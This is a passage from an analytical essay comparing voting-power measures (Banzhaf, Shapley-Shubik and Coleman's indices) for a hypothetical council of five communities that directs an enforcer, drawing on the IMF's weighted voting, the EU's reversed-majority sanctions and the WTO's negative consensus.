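The contrast is just as large in a company where one shareholder has 400 of the 1,000 shares and 600 others have one each. If the 600 toss coins, they split almost evenly, so the large shareholder decides practically every vote. With a shared *p*, the number of them in favour is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 600. The large shareholder decides the result only when that number is between 101 and 500, which happens about 67% of the time.

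*Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) reports an earlier comparison of the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices in joint stock companies. Only the Shapley-Shubik results were inconsistent with independent evidence, which is one reason Leech uses the Banzhaf index for the IMF. But shareholders who barely know of each other may behave quite differently from a few communities that share a border and an enforcer.

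For such communities, the better model probably depends on the proposal. If they separated because they wanted to live differently, A's view on how to bring up children is a poor guide to B's, and it seems reasonable to model their votes as independent coin flips. If the proposal is to repair a faulty enforcer, their opinions may well be correlated. Felsenthal and Machover object that the shared probability is not truly a priori because it makes the voters act like "identical clones". This seems too strong, since two such voters still disagree a third of the time. But they are right that a shared *p* involves an assumption about the members that isn't in the rules. Independence may involve one too, because we can't infer that the communities' votes are unrelated from knowing nothing about how they will vote.

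### Can axioms settle it?

Shapley and Shubik claimed that every other way of assigning power would lead to a logical inconsistency, and they thought this was a stronger argument than any story about how coalitions form. They relied on Shapley's 1953 theorem about cooperative games, in which a coalition can earn any amount and the question is how to divide it. According to a footnote in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, any alternative would conflict with either symmetry (members in equal positions have equal power) or additivity (evaluating two strictly independent parts together gives the same power distribution as evaluating them separately).

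Felsenthal and Machover reply that the claim is false. Shapley's proof depends on adding games together, which works for sums of money but not for voting rules. A coalition that wins under two rules would score 2 in the combined game, but a vote can only pass or fail.

Pradeep Dubey found a version that does work in 1975. As Napel sets it out, the Shapley-Shubik index is the only one that meets four conditions:

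- a member's power depends on its position under the rules and not on its name
- a null member has no power
- the index has the transfer property
- the members' powers add up to 1

The transfer property concerns pairs of rules. Suppose that under one rule A and B must both agree, and under another A and C must. We can combine these into a lenient rule, which passes anything that either rule would pass, and a strict rule, which passes only what both would. The property requires A's power under the two original rules to add up to the same total as its power under the lenient and strict ones. The Shapley-Shubik index meets this, with 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/3 + 1/3. So does the absolute Banzhaf value, with 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4 + 1/4. The Banzhaf index does not, because A's shares add up to 100% under the original rules (50% each) but only 93% under the other two (60% and 33%).

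The absolute Banzhaf value meets the first three conditions, and Dubey and Shapley proved in 1979 that it is the only measure that does so if the powers must add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. The choice between the measures therefore depends on whether the total power in a council is fixed or varies with the rules. Felsenthal and Machover also doubt that a measure of power needs the transfer property.

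Critics of the index find its fixed total particularly odd, since it gives five equal members 20% each whether decisions need a simple majority or unanimity. The shared-probability model partly answers this objection. In that model, the number of other members in favour is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so a member's vote is decisive one time in five at any threshold. Anyone who finds that result absurd probably has reason to reject the assumption of a shared probability too.

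Felsenthal and Machover once held the opposite view. In 1995 they argued that the Shapley-Shubik index was the only reasonable one, because it avoided all the known paradoxes of voting power. Three years later, with William Zwicker, they found a paradox it did not avoid, which arises when a second chamber must also approve every decision. Under the lenient rule above, where A needs either B or C, A has four times the Shapley-Shubik power of B. If a president must also agree, A has five times B's power, although the rule for A, B and C is unchanged. The ratio of A's absolute Banzhaf value to B's is three to one in both cases. In other cases, adding a second chamber can reverse the order in which the Shapley-Shubik index ranks two members.

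Felsenthal and Machover think this may disqualify the index. But we should expect the change if the members share a probability of voting yes. If the president agrees, the proposal is probably popular, so C is likely to support it too, and A needs B less. The result is a fault only if the members' opinions are unrelated.

### Influence or a prize

In the same 1998 paper, Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker separated two ideas that most earlier writers had mixed up. They used "I-power" for a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes, and "P-power" for a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning coalition divides among its members. The Banzhaf measure grew out of the idea of influence. The Shapley-Shubik index grew out of the idea of a prize, as Shapley made explicit in 1962 when he wrote that "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

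James Coleman objected in 1971 that the usual problem for a voting body is to control what the body does, not to divide spoils among the winners. An action has its own consequences for each member, and the winning coalition can't share these out as it likes. If the council of five limits smoke, for example, the air becomes cleaner even in the communities that voted against the limit. Leech also relies on this argument, pointing out that nobody can divide up a public good.

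Felsenthal and Machover add that a theory of bargaining makes little sense for secret ballots. If nobody can check how a member voted, a deal to vote together is hard to enforce, yet the members still have voting power.

Napel gives a good defence of the Shapley-Shubik index that does not require a prize. The details of real proposals are often still open to negotiation. The pivotal member is the least enthusiastic of those whose votes are necessary, so the others have to offer it concessions. It therefore has more influence over the content than a member that would have said yes anyway. The Banzhaf model leaves this out because its proposals come from outside and the members can only accept or reject them.

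Suppose that the council has to decide how much notice a resident must give before leaving a community. E wants 7 days, C 14, A 30, D 60 and B 90. Against any shorter period, A's 30 days has the support of A, D and B, with 75 votes. Against any longer one it has the support of E, C and A, with 65. So the council should settle on 30 days, and A is also the pivotal member if we add up the votes from the shortest period to the longest. If every ordering of the communities' wishes is equally likely, the Shapley-Shubik index shows how often each one gets exactly the rule it wants. (It is only approximate here, since in one ordering out of five the votes divide 50–50 at some point and two neighbouring communities share the middle position.)

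Coleman's objection is weaker here, because the notice period binds every community and there are no spoils to divide. The Shapley-Shubik index can measure influence over a common outcome if the members negotiate over a point on a scale and every ordering of their preferred points is equally likely. It is still the wrong measure of a community's chance of deciding a fixed proposal when the others vote independently.

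### Which measure a council of communities needs

Most decisions of a council that directs an enforcer, such as an amendment that defines aggression or an instruction to keep a border open, apply to every community, whichever way it voted. A measure of influence suits these decisions. For a council that doesn't exist yet, the absolute Banzhaf value seems the better default, partly because it allows comparisons between rules. The Shapley-Shubik index is a useful second measure where the communities will bargain over a number, such as a limit on smoke.

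Both indices are worth calculating because they can lead to different conclusions as well as different figures. For instance, they disagree about whether France and Germany gain by voting together in the Council of the European Union, and they can disagree about whether a higher threshold helps a member.

The idea of a prize fits better if the council divides something among the winners. Suppose the enforcer collects fines, and any coalition with 51 votes can decide who gets the money. The Shapley-Shubik index gives estimated average shares of 45% for A and 3.3% for E. Felsenthal and Machover still consider the index the most reasonable measure of this kind of power, though they doubt that anyone can define such power coherently.

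Napel prefers another measure, the nucleolus, for such cases. It is the division that leaves the most dissatisfied coalition as little dissatisfied as possible. In the bargaining models behind it, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and offers shares only to the members whose votes it needs. The models that lead to the Shapley-Shubik index are less natural, and some require every member to accept the division, whatever the voting rule. In the council of five, the nucleolus gives A 40%, B, C and D 20% each, and E nothing. Every minimal winning coalition then receives 60%, and no other division guarantees all of them as much. D's share is much larger than its 11.7% by the Shapley-Shubik index, because the coalition of B, C and D needs D as much as it needs B or C. E gets nothing because A can join with B or C instead of with D and E, and need give B or C no more than it would have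 to give D.

A single instruction can involve both kinds of power. A, D and E have the 55 votes to tell the enforcer to seize B's harbour and share the revenue among the three of them. The revenue is a prize, and they bargain over how to divide it. But B loses its harbour whatever they agree, so B cares about how often its vote could have changed the result.

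## How the decision threshold separates power to act from power to block

Apart from a brief look at unanimity, every figure so far for the council of five assumes that a decision needs 51 votes. Amendments would probably need more, as they do at the World Bank. A higher threshold can make members both stronger, because the others need their votes more often, and weaker, because less gets passed. A member sometimes wants to pass a decision and sometimes wants to stop one, and a threshold that helps with one usually makes the other harder.

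### Coleman's three measures

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured these two abilities separately and added a measure for the council as a whole. Let *W* be the number of winning coalitions among the 2ⁿ possible ones, and let *s*ᵢ be the number of swings that member *i* has, as before. Then:

- the council's power to act is *W* / 2ⁿ
- member *i*'s power to prevent action is *s*ᵢ / *W*
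- member *i*'s power to initiate action is *s*ᵢ / (2ⁿ − *W*)

The power to act is the probability that a proposal passes if every member votes by tossing a fair coin. The other two measures use the same count of swings but divide it by different totals. The power to prevent action is the share of passing vote patterns in which member *i* could have stopped the proposal by switching to no. The power to initiate action is the share of failing vote patterns in which *i* could have made the proposal pass by switching to yes.

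If exactly half of all coalitions win, *W* and 2ⁿ − *W* are equal, so both powers are *s*ᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹, the absolute Banzhaf value. Exactly half win under a simple majority if no vote can tie, because either a coalition or the members outside it must then win. The council of five can tie, because A and D together have 50 votes, and so do B, C and E. Neither of these coalitions wins, so 15 of the 32 coalitions win instead of 16.

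*The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* (Leech, 2002) shows that the absolute Banzhaf value is the harmonic mean of the two powers, an average that lies closer to the smaller one when they differ. Many authors have therefore treated Coleman's measures as the Banzhaf index under another name, but very different pairs of powers can give the same value. A member that can block every proposal that would otherwise pass, but can rescue only a tenth of those that would otherwise fail, has an absolute value of 18%, the same as a member under another rule with 18% on both measures.

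Coleman found that the UN Security Council was almost unable to act from the start, and that enlarging it made this slightly worse. Under the simplified rules used earlier, which treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, 2.8% of possible vote patterns passed a resolution when the Council had 11 members, and 2.6% do now that it has 15. Coleman was not predicting how governments would vote.

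### From 51 votes to unanimity

The table gives each community's power to prevent action, followed by its power to initiate it.

| Threshold | Winning coalitions | Power to act | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 15 | 47% | 73% / 65% | 33% / 29% | 33% / 29% | 20% / 18% | 7% / 6% |
| 67 | 9 | 28% | 100% / 39% | 56% / 22% | 33% / 13% | 33% / 13% | 11% / 4% |
| 85 | 4 | 12.5% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 14% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
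| 100 | 1 | 3% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 3% |

At a threshold of 67 votes, A has a veto, because the other four communities have only 60 votes between them. But to pass anything, A now needs the support of B and one other community, or of both C and D, so its power to initiate action drops from 65% to 39%. A dictator would score 100% on both the power to block and the power to initiate action. The United States has a similar veto over the IMF's most important decisions, and John Maynard Keynes warned in 1943 that the high threshold behind it would also limit what the Americans could get passed.

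At 85, A, B and C together have exactly enough votes, and nothing passes unless all three agree. Each holds a third of the Banzhaf index, so A has no more power with 40 votes than C has with 20. D and E are null because the three large communities don't need them when they agree, and D and E can't make up the missing votes when one of the three refuses. But at 86, the three large communities are one vote short and need D or E, so both have some power again.

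E gains very little from any of these changes. At every threshold from 51 to 100, it has at most one swing, so its chance of deciding a vote is never better than 1 in 16. Its power to prevent action rises from 7% at 51 to 11% at 67, but only because fewer proposals pass while E can still break just one winning coalition.

As the threshold rises, the power to act falls much faster in large councils. At a threshold of 60%, the council of five would pass 41% of vote patterns. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives a figure of 20% for the IMF's 191 members. With so many members, coin-flip votes cluster around half of the total, so even a modest increase in the threshold makes most patterns fail.

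These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independent voting. In the Shapley-Shubik model, where the communities share a probability of voting yes, the council's power to act falls more slowly, from 48% at a threshold of 51 to 37% at 67, 25% at 85 and 17% under unanimity. The gap between the two models is much wider in a large council. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) puts the power to act of the Council of the European Union, under the rules in force from 2007 to 2014, at 2% with fair coins and 27.5% with a shared probability. A low figure from the fair-coin model alone is therefore weak evidence that a council will be paralysed. But in both models, raising the threshold in the council of five makes decisions harder to pass.

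### Does A gain from a threshold of 67?

Raising the threshold from 51 to 67 slightly lowers A's share of the Banzhaf index, from 44% to 42.9%, but raises its Shapley-Shubik index from 45% to 53.3%.

A loses four of its 11 swings, because it can no longer pass a decision with B alone, with C alone, with D and E, or with C and E. It gains two, because B, C and D together now need its vote, as do all four of the other communities together. The other communities' swings fall from 14 to 12, so A now has 9 of 21 swings instead of 11 of 25.

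The Shapley-Shubik index weights these changes very differently. The four lost swings correspond to 20 of the 120 joining orders and the two new ones to 30, so A is pivotal in 64 orders instead of 54. Most of the gain comes from the 24 orders in which A joins last. A is pivotal in all of them at a threshold of 67 but in none at 51, where the other four can pass the decision without it. The chance that the other four all vote yes is one in 16 if each tosses a coin, but one in five if they all have the same probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

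The disagreement therefore depends on how often A expects to face the other four alone. If the communities tend to agree, A will often be the only one that could object, and its veto is valuable. If their opinions are unrelated, this rarely happens, and A loses more from being unable to act with a single ally. Its chance of deciding a vote then falls from 69% to 56%.

Neither index shows that A's ability to stop decisions has grown while its ability to pass them has shrunk. A should prefer a threshold of 67 if it mostly wants to keep the present rules, and 51 if it has plans for the enforcer. For this reason, Leech recommends using Coleman's measures alongside the Banzhaf index when a body requires more than a simple majority.

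### Adding a headcount

High thresholds can fail to protect small members, although people often defend them on that ground. In the council of five, a threshold of 85 protects the three largest communities and leaves the two smallest with nothing. E has a veto only if the threshold is above 95, which amounts to requiring unanimity.

Adding a headcount works better. Suppose an amendment needs 67 votes and the agreement of at least four of the five communities. This resembles "voting by count and account", described earlier, and the double majority of the Council of the European Union. Five coalitions win: all five communities together, and the four groups that leave out one community other than A. B, C, D and E can't pass an amendment without A because they have only 60 votes between them.

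| Community | Votes | Banzhaf index at 51 | At 67 | At 85 | At 67 with four communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| B | 25 | 20% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| D | 10 | 12% | 14.3% | 0 | 17.6% |
| E | 5 | 4% | 4.8% | 0 | 17.6% |

The headcount rule is about as strict as a threshold of 85, with five winning coalitions instead of four, but it distributes power quite differently. E has as much power as B, although B has five times as many votes. E's gain is absolute as well as relative, since it has three swings instead of one, which triples its chance of deciding a vote. Its power to prevent action rises to 60%. D and E, with only 15 votes between them, can now block any amendment together.

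With the headcount, A keeps its veto, but its power to initiate action falls to 19%, less than half of what it had at a threshold of 67 without the headcount. A may well refuse to join on these terms, or accept them for amendments but not for instructions, which may be urgent.

### When nothing passes

A veto is useful only if its holder can accept what happens when the council does nothing. Leech discusses an example of Coleman's in which several farmers own land along a stream and any one of them can pollute it. If we treat this as a vote on whether to pollute, a single yes is enough, so with five farmers, 31 of the 32 possible voting patterns lead to a dirty stream. Each farmer's power to initiate pollution is 100%, but each one's power to prevent it is only 1 in 31. Cleaning up the stream would probably take a majority, so a farmer who wants clean water would have to persuade neighbours.

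Suppose that smoke from A's factories drifts over E, and the rules set no limit on smoke. E needs 67 votes to amend the rules, and A can block the amendment, so the smoke continues. If the rules instead banned smoke from crossing a border without the council's permission, A would need 67 votes to get that permission, and its veto would not help. The weights and the threshold are the same in both cases. A high threshold protects the existing rules, whether or not they are what a small community needs.

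The European Union has deliberately changed a default of this kind. Its Stability and Growth Pact limits a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP and its debt to 60%. If a country exceeds these limits, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can open a procedure that may end in a fine. Until 2011, a sanction needed approval from a qualified majority of the other governments, meaning about 74% of the votes from countries with at least 62% of the population.

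*Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis* (Seng and Biesenbender, 2012) argues that governments had little reason to be strict, since any of them might be accused next. In 2003, France and Germany gathered a blocking minority when the Commission moved against them. The Commission had opened 36 procedures since 1999, but the Council had never imposed a deposit or a fine.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) reversed the voting rule for deposits and most fines. When the Commission recommends one of these sanctions, it takes effect unless the Council rejects it by a qualified majority within ten days. Seng and Biesenbender calculate the effect when Germany is accused and the 16 other euro countries vote. Under the old rule, France and Italy could block a sanction by themselves. Under the new rule, opponents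 need at least eight countries, or 15 of the 16 if the opposition comes from the smallest countries.

Antonakakis and colleagues calculate that the reversal cut the power of France, Germany or Italy to prevent action from 85% to under 6%, although no country's votes had changed. This is because the old rule required a qualified majority to impose a sanction, while the new one requires the same majority to reject it. So a country's power to prevent a sanction under the new rule equals its power to initiate one under the old rule.

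Even after the reversal, the Council first had to decide that the country had failed to act, and the Commission then had to recommend a fine. The 2011 regulation kept the ordinary voting rule for the decision that the country had failed to act, so a blocking minority could still stop the procedure at that point. In December 2011, the leaders of the euro countries agreed to extend the reversed vote to every decision in the procedure.

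### Negative consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization has a more extreme version. When a panel rules on a trade dispute, the members adopt its report unless all of them agree to reject it, a rule known as negative consensus. The country that won the case would have to agree to the rejection, so in practice this doesn't happen. Before 1995, under the earlier trade agreement, adoption required a consensus in favour, so the country that lost could block it. *Reverse Majority Voting in Comparative Perspective* (Van Aken and Artige, 2013) treats the WTO's procedure and the EU's fiscal rules as two cases of the same kind of voting.

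Most other WTO decisions still need an ordinary consensus, which any member can block. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) describes a gap in effectiveness between the organisation's political bodies and its dispute settlement, and suggests voting as a last resort when the political bodies cannot agree.

Both systems apply to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel reports. Its rulings also stand unless everyone rejects them, but appointing its members takes an ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. A country that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body that can't hear the appeal, which keeps the panel's ruling from becoming binding unless the parties have arranged another form of appeal. At the end of 2024, WTO members had still not agreed on how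 to restore the system.

Negative consensus was still in place, but one country had found a step that required a positive decision. A council of communities could have the same problem. Suppose the enforcer's rulings stand by default, but its computing budget needs 67 votes every year. A could then stop all enforcement by withholding its votes for the budget, however well the rules protect each ruling.

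### If the enforcer's ruling stands

So far the enforcer has acted only on the council's instructions. Suppose instead that it applies the rules by itself, and that each of its rulings stands unless 67 votes overturn it. A ruling then survives if its supporters have at least 34 votes, because the others have at most 66. The smallest groups that can protect a ruling are:

- A, with 40 votes
- B and C, with 45
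- B and D, with 35
- C, D and E, with 35

In effect, this is a threshold of 34 votes for keeping a ruling. Although the threshold is below half, it can't produce contradictory orders here, because 34 votes can only leave the ruling in place. Leech thinks the theory doesn't need the customary ban on thresholds below half, and gives the example of a fire alarm, which any one person can raise.

If D's militia crosses into C and the enforcer must wait for an instruction with 67 votes, A can leave C undefended by withholding its votes. Under the reversed rule, the enforcer acts unless the council stops it, and D would need the votes of both A and B to call it off, assuming that C votes to be defended. A can no longer block a ruling alone, but by withholding its votes it can keep the council from overturning one.

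This is not always good for the weaker party, because the same rule also protects the enforcer's mistakes. If the enforcer mistakes E's fishing boats for an attack on D and closes E's harbour, the harbour stays closed as long as A wants it closed, or B and D both do. With coin-flip voting, a ruling survives in 23 of the 32 voting patterns, whether or not it is correct. So the case for a reversed default depends partly on how often the enforcer is right, which we cannot work out from the voting rules.

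A ruling in E's favour against A is harder to defend. A has 40 votes towards overturning it and needs 27 more, so E has to win over two of B, C and D. The headcount would help here too, because if overturning a ruling takes four communities as well as 67 votes, any two communities can protect it and E needs only one ally.

The council could also bar the accused from voting, as the EU does in its deficit procedure. Without A, 60 votes remain, and a 67% threshold requires 41 of them. B and C could overturn the ruling together, but no group could do so without both, so E would be safe with the support of either one.

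## Weighted voting at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis and monitors the economic policies of its 191 members. The United States has 16.49% of the votes and Tuvalu has 0.03%. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the most important ones need 85% of all votes. In the council of five, a threshold of 85 gave A the same Banzhaf index as C, which has half as many votes. At the IMF, the United States and Japan have much the same index for decisions that need 85%, even though the United States, unlike Japan, can block them alone.

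### Where the votes come from

Each member pays a subscription, called its quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy. This quota is unrelated to the threshold. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* give each member one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) in its quota. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, and its value depends on a basket of major currencies. Members also have basic votes, which are divided equally among them and together make up 5.502% of all votes.

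With 191 members, this comes to 1,452 basic votes each. The United States has a quota of SDR 82,994.2 million, according to the IMF, which gives it 829,942 votes, or 831,394 with basic votes included. Tuvalu has 25 votes from its quota and 1,477 in all. Basic votes cut the ratio of American to Tuvaluan votes from about 33,000 to 563, but they lower the American share of all votes only from 17.4% to 16.5%.

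The founders added basic votes because weighted voting was then a radical idea for an international organisation, and they wanted to keep something of the legal equality of states. But they gave each member a fixed 250 basic votes, which did not grow when quotas did. Leech reports that basic votes fell from over 14% of the total in 1956 to 2.1% in 1999, although many small countries had joined in the meantime. A reform the IMF proposed in 2008 raised them and fixed their total as a share of all votes. A council of communities that wants to protect its smallest members with extra votes should probably set those votes as a fixed share of the total from the start.

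For a few decisions, members' votes also depend on how much they have borrowed and how much of their currency the IMF has lent out. When the IMF considers waiving its lending conditions for a member, or cutting off one that misuses its loans, members lose one vote for every SDR 400,000 they have borrowed, and members whose currencies have been lent out gain votes at the same rate. A country that has borrowed an amount equal to its quota loses a quarter of its quota votes. This gives creditors more say over the use of their money, but it gives less say to the countries these decisions affect most.

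### Two boards and the constituencies

The Board of Governors has one governor for each member, usually its finance minister or central bank head, and normally meets once a year. It keeps certain powers, such as admitting members and changing quotas, and leaves most other business to the Executive Board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the Executive Board has 25 directors and can approve a loan programme with half of the votes.

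A few large members have a director to themselves. The others form groups called constituencies, and each constituency elects one director. The director casts all the group's votes as a unit, even if its members disagree. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists one director who casts both Armenia's 2,752 votes and Belgium's 65,571. If Armenia opposes a loan that the director supports, Armenia's votes still count in favour.

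A country that dominates its constituency therefore controls more votes than its own. In 1999 Italy had 3.3% of the votes, but the Italian director cast 4.27% on behalf of a group of Mediterranean countries. Italy had more than half of its group's votes, and Canada, Brazil, India, Argentina and Switzerland each had more than half of theirs. If such a group decides by a majority of votes, its largest member is a dictator and the other members have no voting power.

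Leech did not calculate power in two stages, first within the group and then on the board, because the groups are not fixed and do not all choose their directors in the same way. The Scandinavian countries, for instance, take turns. Petróczy describes a 2008 study by Aleskerov and colleagues that did use two stages. It multiplied a country's influence in its group by the group's influence on the board, and also allowed for which countries were likely to cooperate. For decisions that need 85% of the vote, it gave the Dutch group more power than the United States. That result is hard to take at face value, because the United States can block any such decision alone and the Dutch group cannot.

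The Executive Board also selects the IMF's managing director, and when there are three candidates, the usual count of yes and no votes doesn't apply. Petróczy cites simulations by Mayer and Napel (2020) in which the United States did best if the candidate with the most votes won. The other directors did better with a runoff or with votes between each pair of candidates. So a large member's influence also depends on how the council chooses among more than two options.

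### What it takes to change the rules

Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists the exceptions, which need 70% or 85% of all votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Setting interest charges or suspending a member's voting rights requires 70%, while changing quotas, selling gold or creating new SDRs requires 85%.

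The Board of Governors must approve an amendment to the Articles, and then three-fifths of the members, with 85% of all votes, must accept it. With 191 members, three-fifths means 115, so any 77 can block an amendment, even the 77 smallest, which together have only 3.8% of the votes. The three-fifths requirement has probably mattered at least once. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* (2025), an amendment on the IMF's investments took effect with 113 acceptances, exactly the number it then needed.

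Three provisions can change only if every member accepts:

- a member may withdraw at any time
- its quota can't change without its consent
- the official value of its currency, if it has one under the Articles, can't change unless the member proposes it

A withdrawal takes effect on the day the IMF receives notice. Abolishing the right to leave would require every member's consent, so Tuvalu alone could stop the other 190 members from doing it. Nozick's framework needs this kind of limit.

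The Articles give less protection against a change of interpretation. The Executive Board decides by simple majority what a provision means. Any member can then refer the question to the Board of Governors, where a committee decides it, with each committee member casting one vote. The committee's ruling stands unless the governors overturn it with 85% of all votes. This is the reversed default described in the last section, so the United States can stop the governors from overturning a ruling, but it can't block a ruling in the first place.

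The IMF's emergency rule might suit an AI enforcer better. With 85% of all votes, the Executive Board can suspend certain rules on the IMF's operations for up to a year, but a simple majority can end the suspension at any time. A similar rule in a council of communities would make it hard to lift the enforcer's usual limits and fairly easy to restore them.

### Keynes and the American veto

When British and American officials planned the IMF in 1943, the Americans wanted major decisions to need four-fifths of the votes. They expected to hold about a third, enough to block any major decision they disliked. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, preferred simple majorities. In May, in his first speech in the House of Lords, he warned that the American plan might allow the gold-producing countries to stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar, even if far too much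 gold was flowing in. In July he wrote to the economist Jacob Viner that the four-fifths rule would limit American power to change things "as much as it would increase its power to stop undesired changes".

The original Articles, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required four-fifths of all votes for any change in quotas. A veto therefore required more than 20% of the votes, and the American share was falling. Leech writes that the threshold was raised to 85% in 1969 so that the United States could contribute less and still keep its veto. The change came in stages, since amendments still needed only four-fifths in 1976. The United States now has 16.49% of the votes, which is too few for a veto at 80% but about 1.5 percentage points above the level needed at 85%.

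A higher threshold makes blocking easier for everyone else too, as Keynes pointed out. Adding up the votes Petróczy lists for each member shows that no two countries can block an 85% decision without the United States. But Japan and China can do so with any one of Germany, France, Britain or Italy, and those four European countries can do so by themselves with 16.4%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short with 14.1%. With Indonesia, they would have 15.1% and could block.

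### Power at 50% and at 85%

Leech used the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55% and Japan 6.3%, to calculate how the threshold affects the Board of Governors. The last two columns give Coleman's measures of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, in that order.

| Threshold | Power to act | US Banzhaf index | Japan Banzhaf index | US prevent / initiate | Japan prevent / initiate |
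|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 76% / 76% | 17% / 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 98% / 28% | 41% / 12% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 99.99% / 3.3% | 79% / 2.6% |
| 85% | 0.0012% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 100% / 0.0012% | 99.8% / 0.0012% |

When a decision needs a 50% majority, the United States has a much larger share of the power than of the votes, and every other member has a slightly smaller one. The pattern is similar on the Executive Board, though the American power index is a little lower there, at 22.3%. Petróczy found the same pattern with more recent vote shares. The United States has 16.49% of the votes and a power index of 23.26%, while Japan has 6.14% of the votes and an index of 5.54%.

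This is because the other members' coin-flip votes tend to cancel out, as in the company with one large shareholder. The other members hold 83.5% of the votes, so their yes votes average just under 42% of the total and are usually within about seven points of that. The United States has a swing whenever those yes votes make up between 33.5% and 50% of the total, which happens about three times in four.

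With an 85% threshold, the American index falls to 2.91% in Petróczy's figures, the same as for Japan, China and Germany. France and Britain have 2.89%. A proposal passes only if the other members supply at least 68.5% of the votes, which almost never happens when members vote by coin flip. When it does, the total is usually barely over the threshold, so the proposal would fail if any one of the large members voted no. This gives the large members almost the same number of swings. In Leech's figures, an American switch to yes would make a failing proposal pass only about one time in 80,000.

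Although their indices are equal, the United States can block a proposal alone and Japan can't. A proposal supported by every member except Japan has 94% of the votes and passes, while one supported by every member except the United States has 83.5% and fails. The index gives this difference almost no weight because near-unanimous votes are a tiny fraction of all possible voting patterns.

Real proposals are much more likely to have wide support. Before proposing that the IMF create new SDRs, for example, the managing director must make sure that members broadly favour the idea. The shared-probability model of the Shapley-Shubik index allows for such agreement. At a threshold of 85%, a rough calculation of the index that treats the smaller members as a continuous mass of votes gives the United States about 18% and Japan 6% or 7%.

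Coleman's measures don't clearly show a veto either. When a decision requires 70% of the votes, the American power to prevent action is 99.99%, yet the other members have 82% of the votes and can pass the decision without the United States.

Leech concludes that the IMF should take every decision by simple majority, and that the United States should support this because its chance of deciding a vote is highest when the threshold is 50%. As with A in the council of five, this is good advice only if the United States wants new decisions more than it wants to keep the present rules.

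### A threshold that fits the votes

Petróczy looked for the voting threshold that brings members' shares of the Banzhaf index closest to their shares of the votes. A threshold of about 58% minimizes the total gap and gives the United States 16.94% of the index. A threshold of 60% minimizes the largest proportional gap, which belongs to Djibouti, whose share of the index is about 15% larger than its share of the votes.

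The size of the American block helps to explain these results. If the other members vote by coin flip, the yes votes average about 58% when the United States is in favour and 42% when it is against. A threshold of 50% falls between these averages, so a smaller member is less likely to make the difference. At a threshold of 58%, the other members are decisive more often and the United States less often. In Leech's figures for 1999, raising the threshold from 50% to 60% cuts the American chance of deciding a vote from 76% to 43%, while Japan's rises from 16.7% to 18%.

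The drawback of a 58% threshold is that the council would find it harder to act, since only 26% of vote patterns pass a decision. Petróczy argues that a threshold is easier to change than the weights, which usually depend on other agreements. This seems doubtful at the IMF, because the thresholds are part of the Articles and the United States can block any amendment that would reduce its power.

Changing the weights can also give a country more power even as its voting weight falls. Petróczy cites a 1980 study by Dreyer and Schotter, which found this effect for 38 countries under a planned revision of the Articles, using the Banzhaf index. Leech would instead choose the weights by computer, so that each member's power matches its contribution.

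### Waiting for Congress

In December 2010 the governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas, gave emerging economies a larger share and made every seat on the Executive Board elected. The American government supported it but could not formally accept it without Congress, which kept nearly all the other members waiting until it agreed in December 2015. According to the IMF, the amendment on the Executive Board, which the quota increases depended on, took effect on 26 January 2016. If A's assembly has to ratify amendments, a majority in that assembly could delay the council of five in the same way.

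In December 2023, the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, and the IMF has been waiting for Congress again since then. The increase would raise total quotas from SDR 476.4 billion to about SDR 715 billion, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). No increase takes effect until members with at least 85% of quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2025).

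The United States, Italy, Mexico and Argentina were not among them. The United States has 17.4% of quotas, so even if every other member consented, the total would be only 82.6%, short of the required share. The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2025 that Congress had not authorised the increase, although both the Biden and Trump administrations had requested it in their budgets.

The Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority, but the increase cannot take effect without American consent. The Board has extended the deadline repeatedly, six months at a time. In May 2026 it moved the date to 15 November, as the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records. The American quota was still unchanged in October, and in late November the IMF's page on quotas still mentioned only the increases from the 2010 reform, so the 2023 increase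 had apparently not taken effect almost three years after the governors approved it.

The delay does the United States fairly little harm. The IMF can still lend under the old quotas, partly because most of its creditors have made it separate loans. In October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The United States also keeps its veto either way, because an equal percentage increase leaves every member's share of quotas unchanged.

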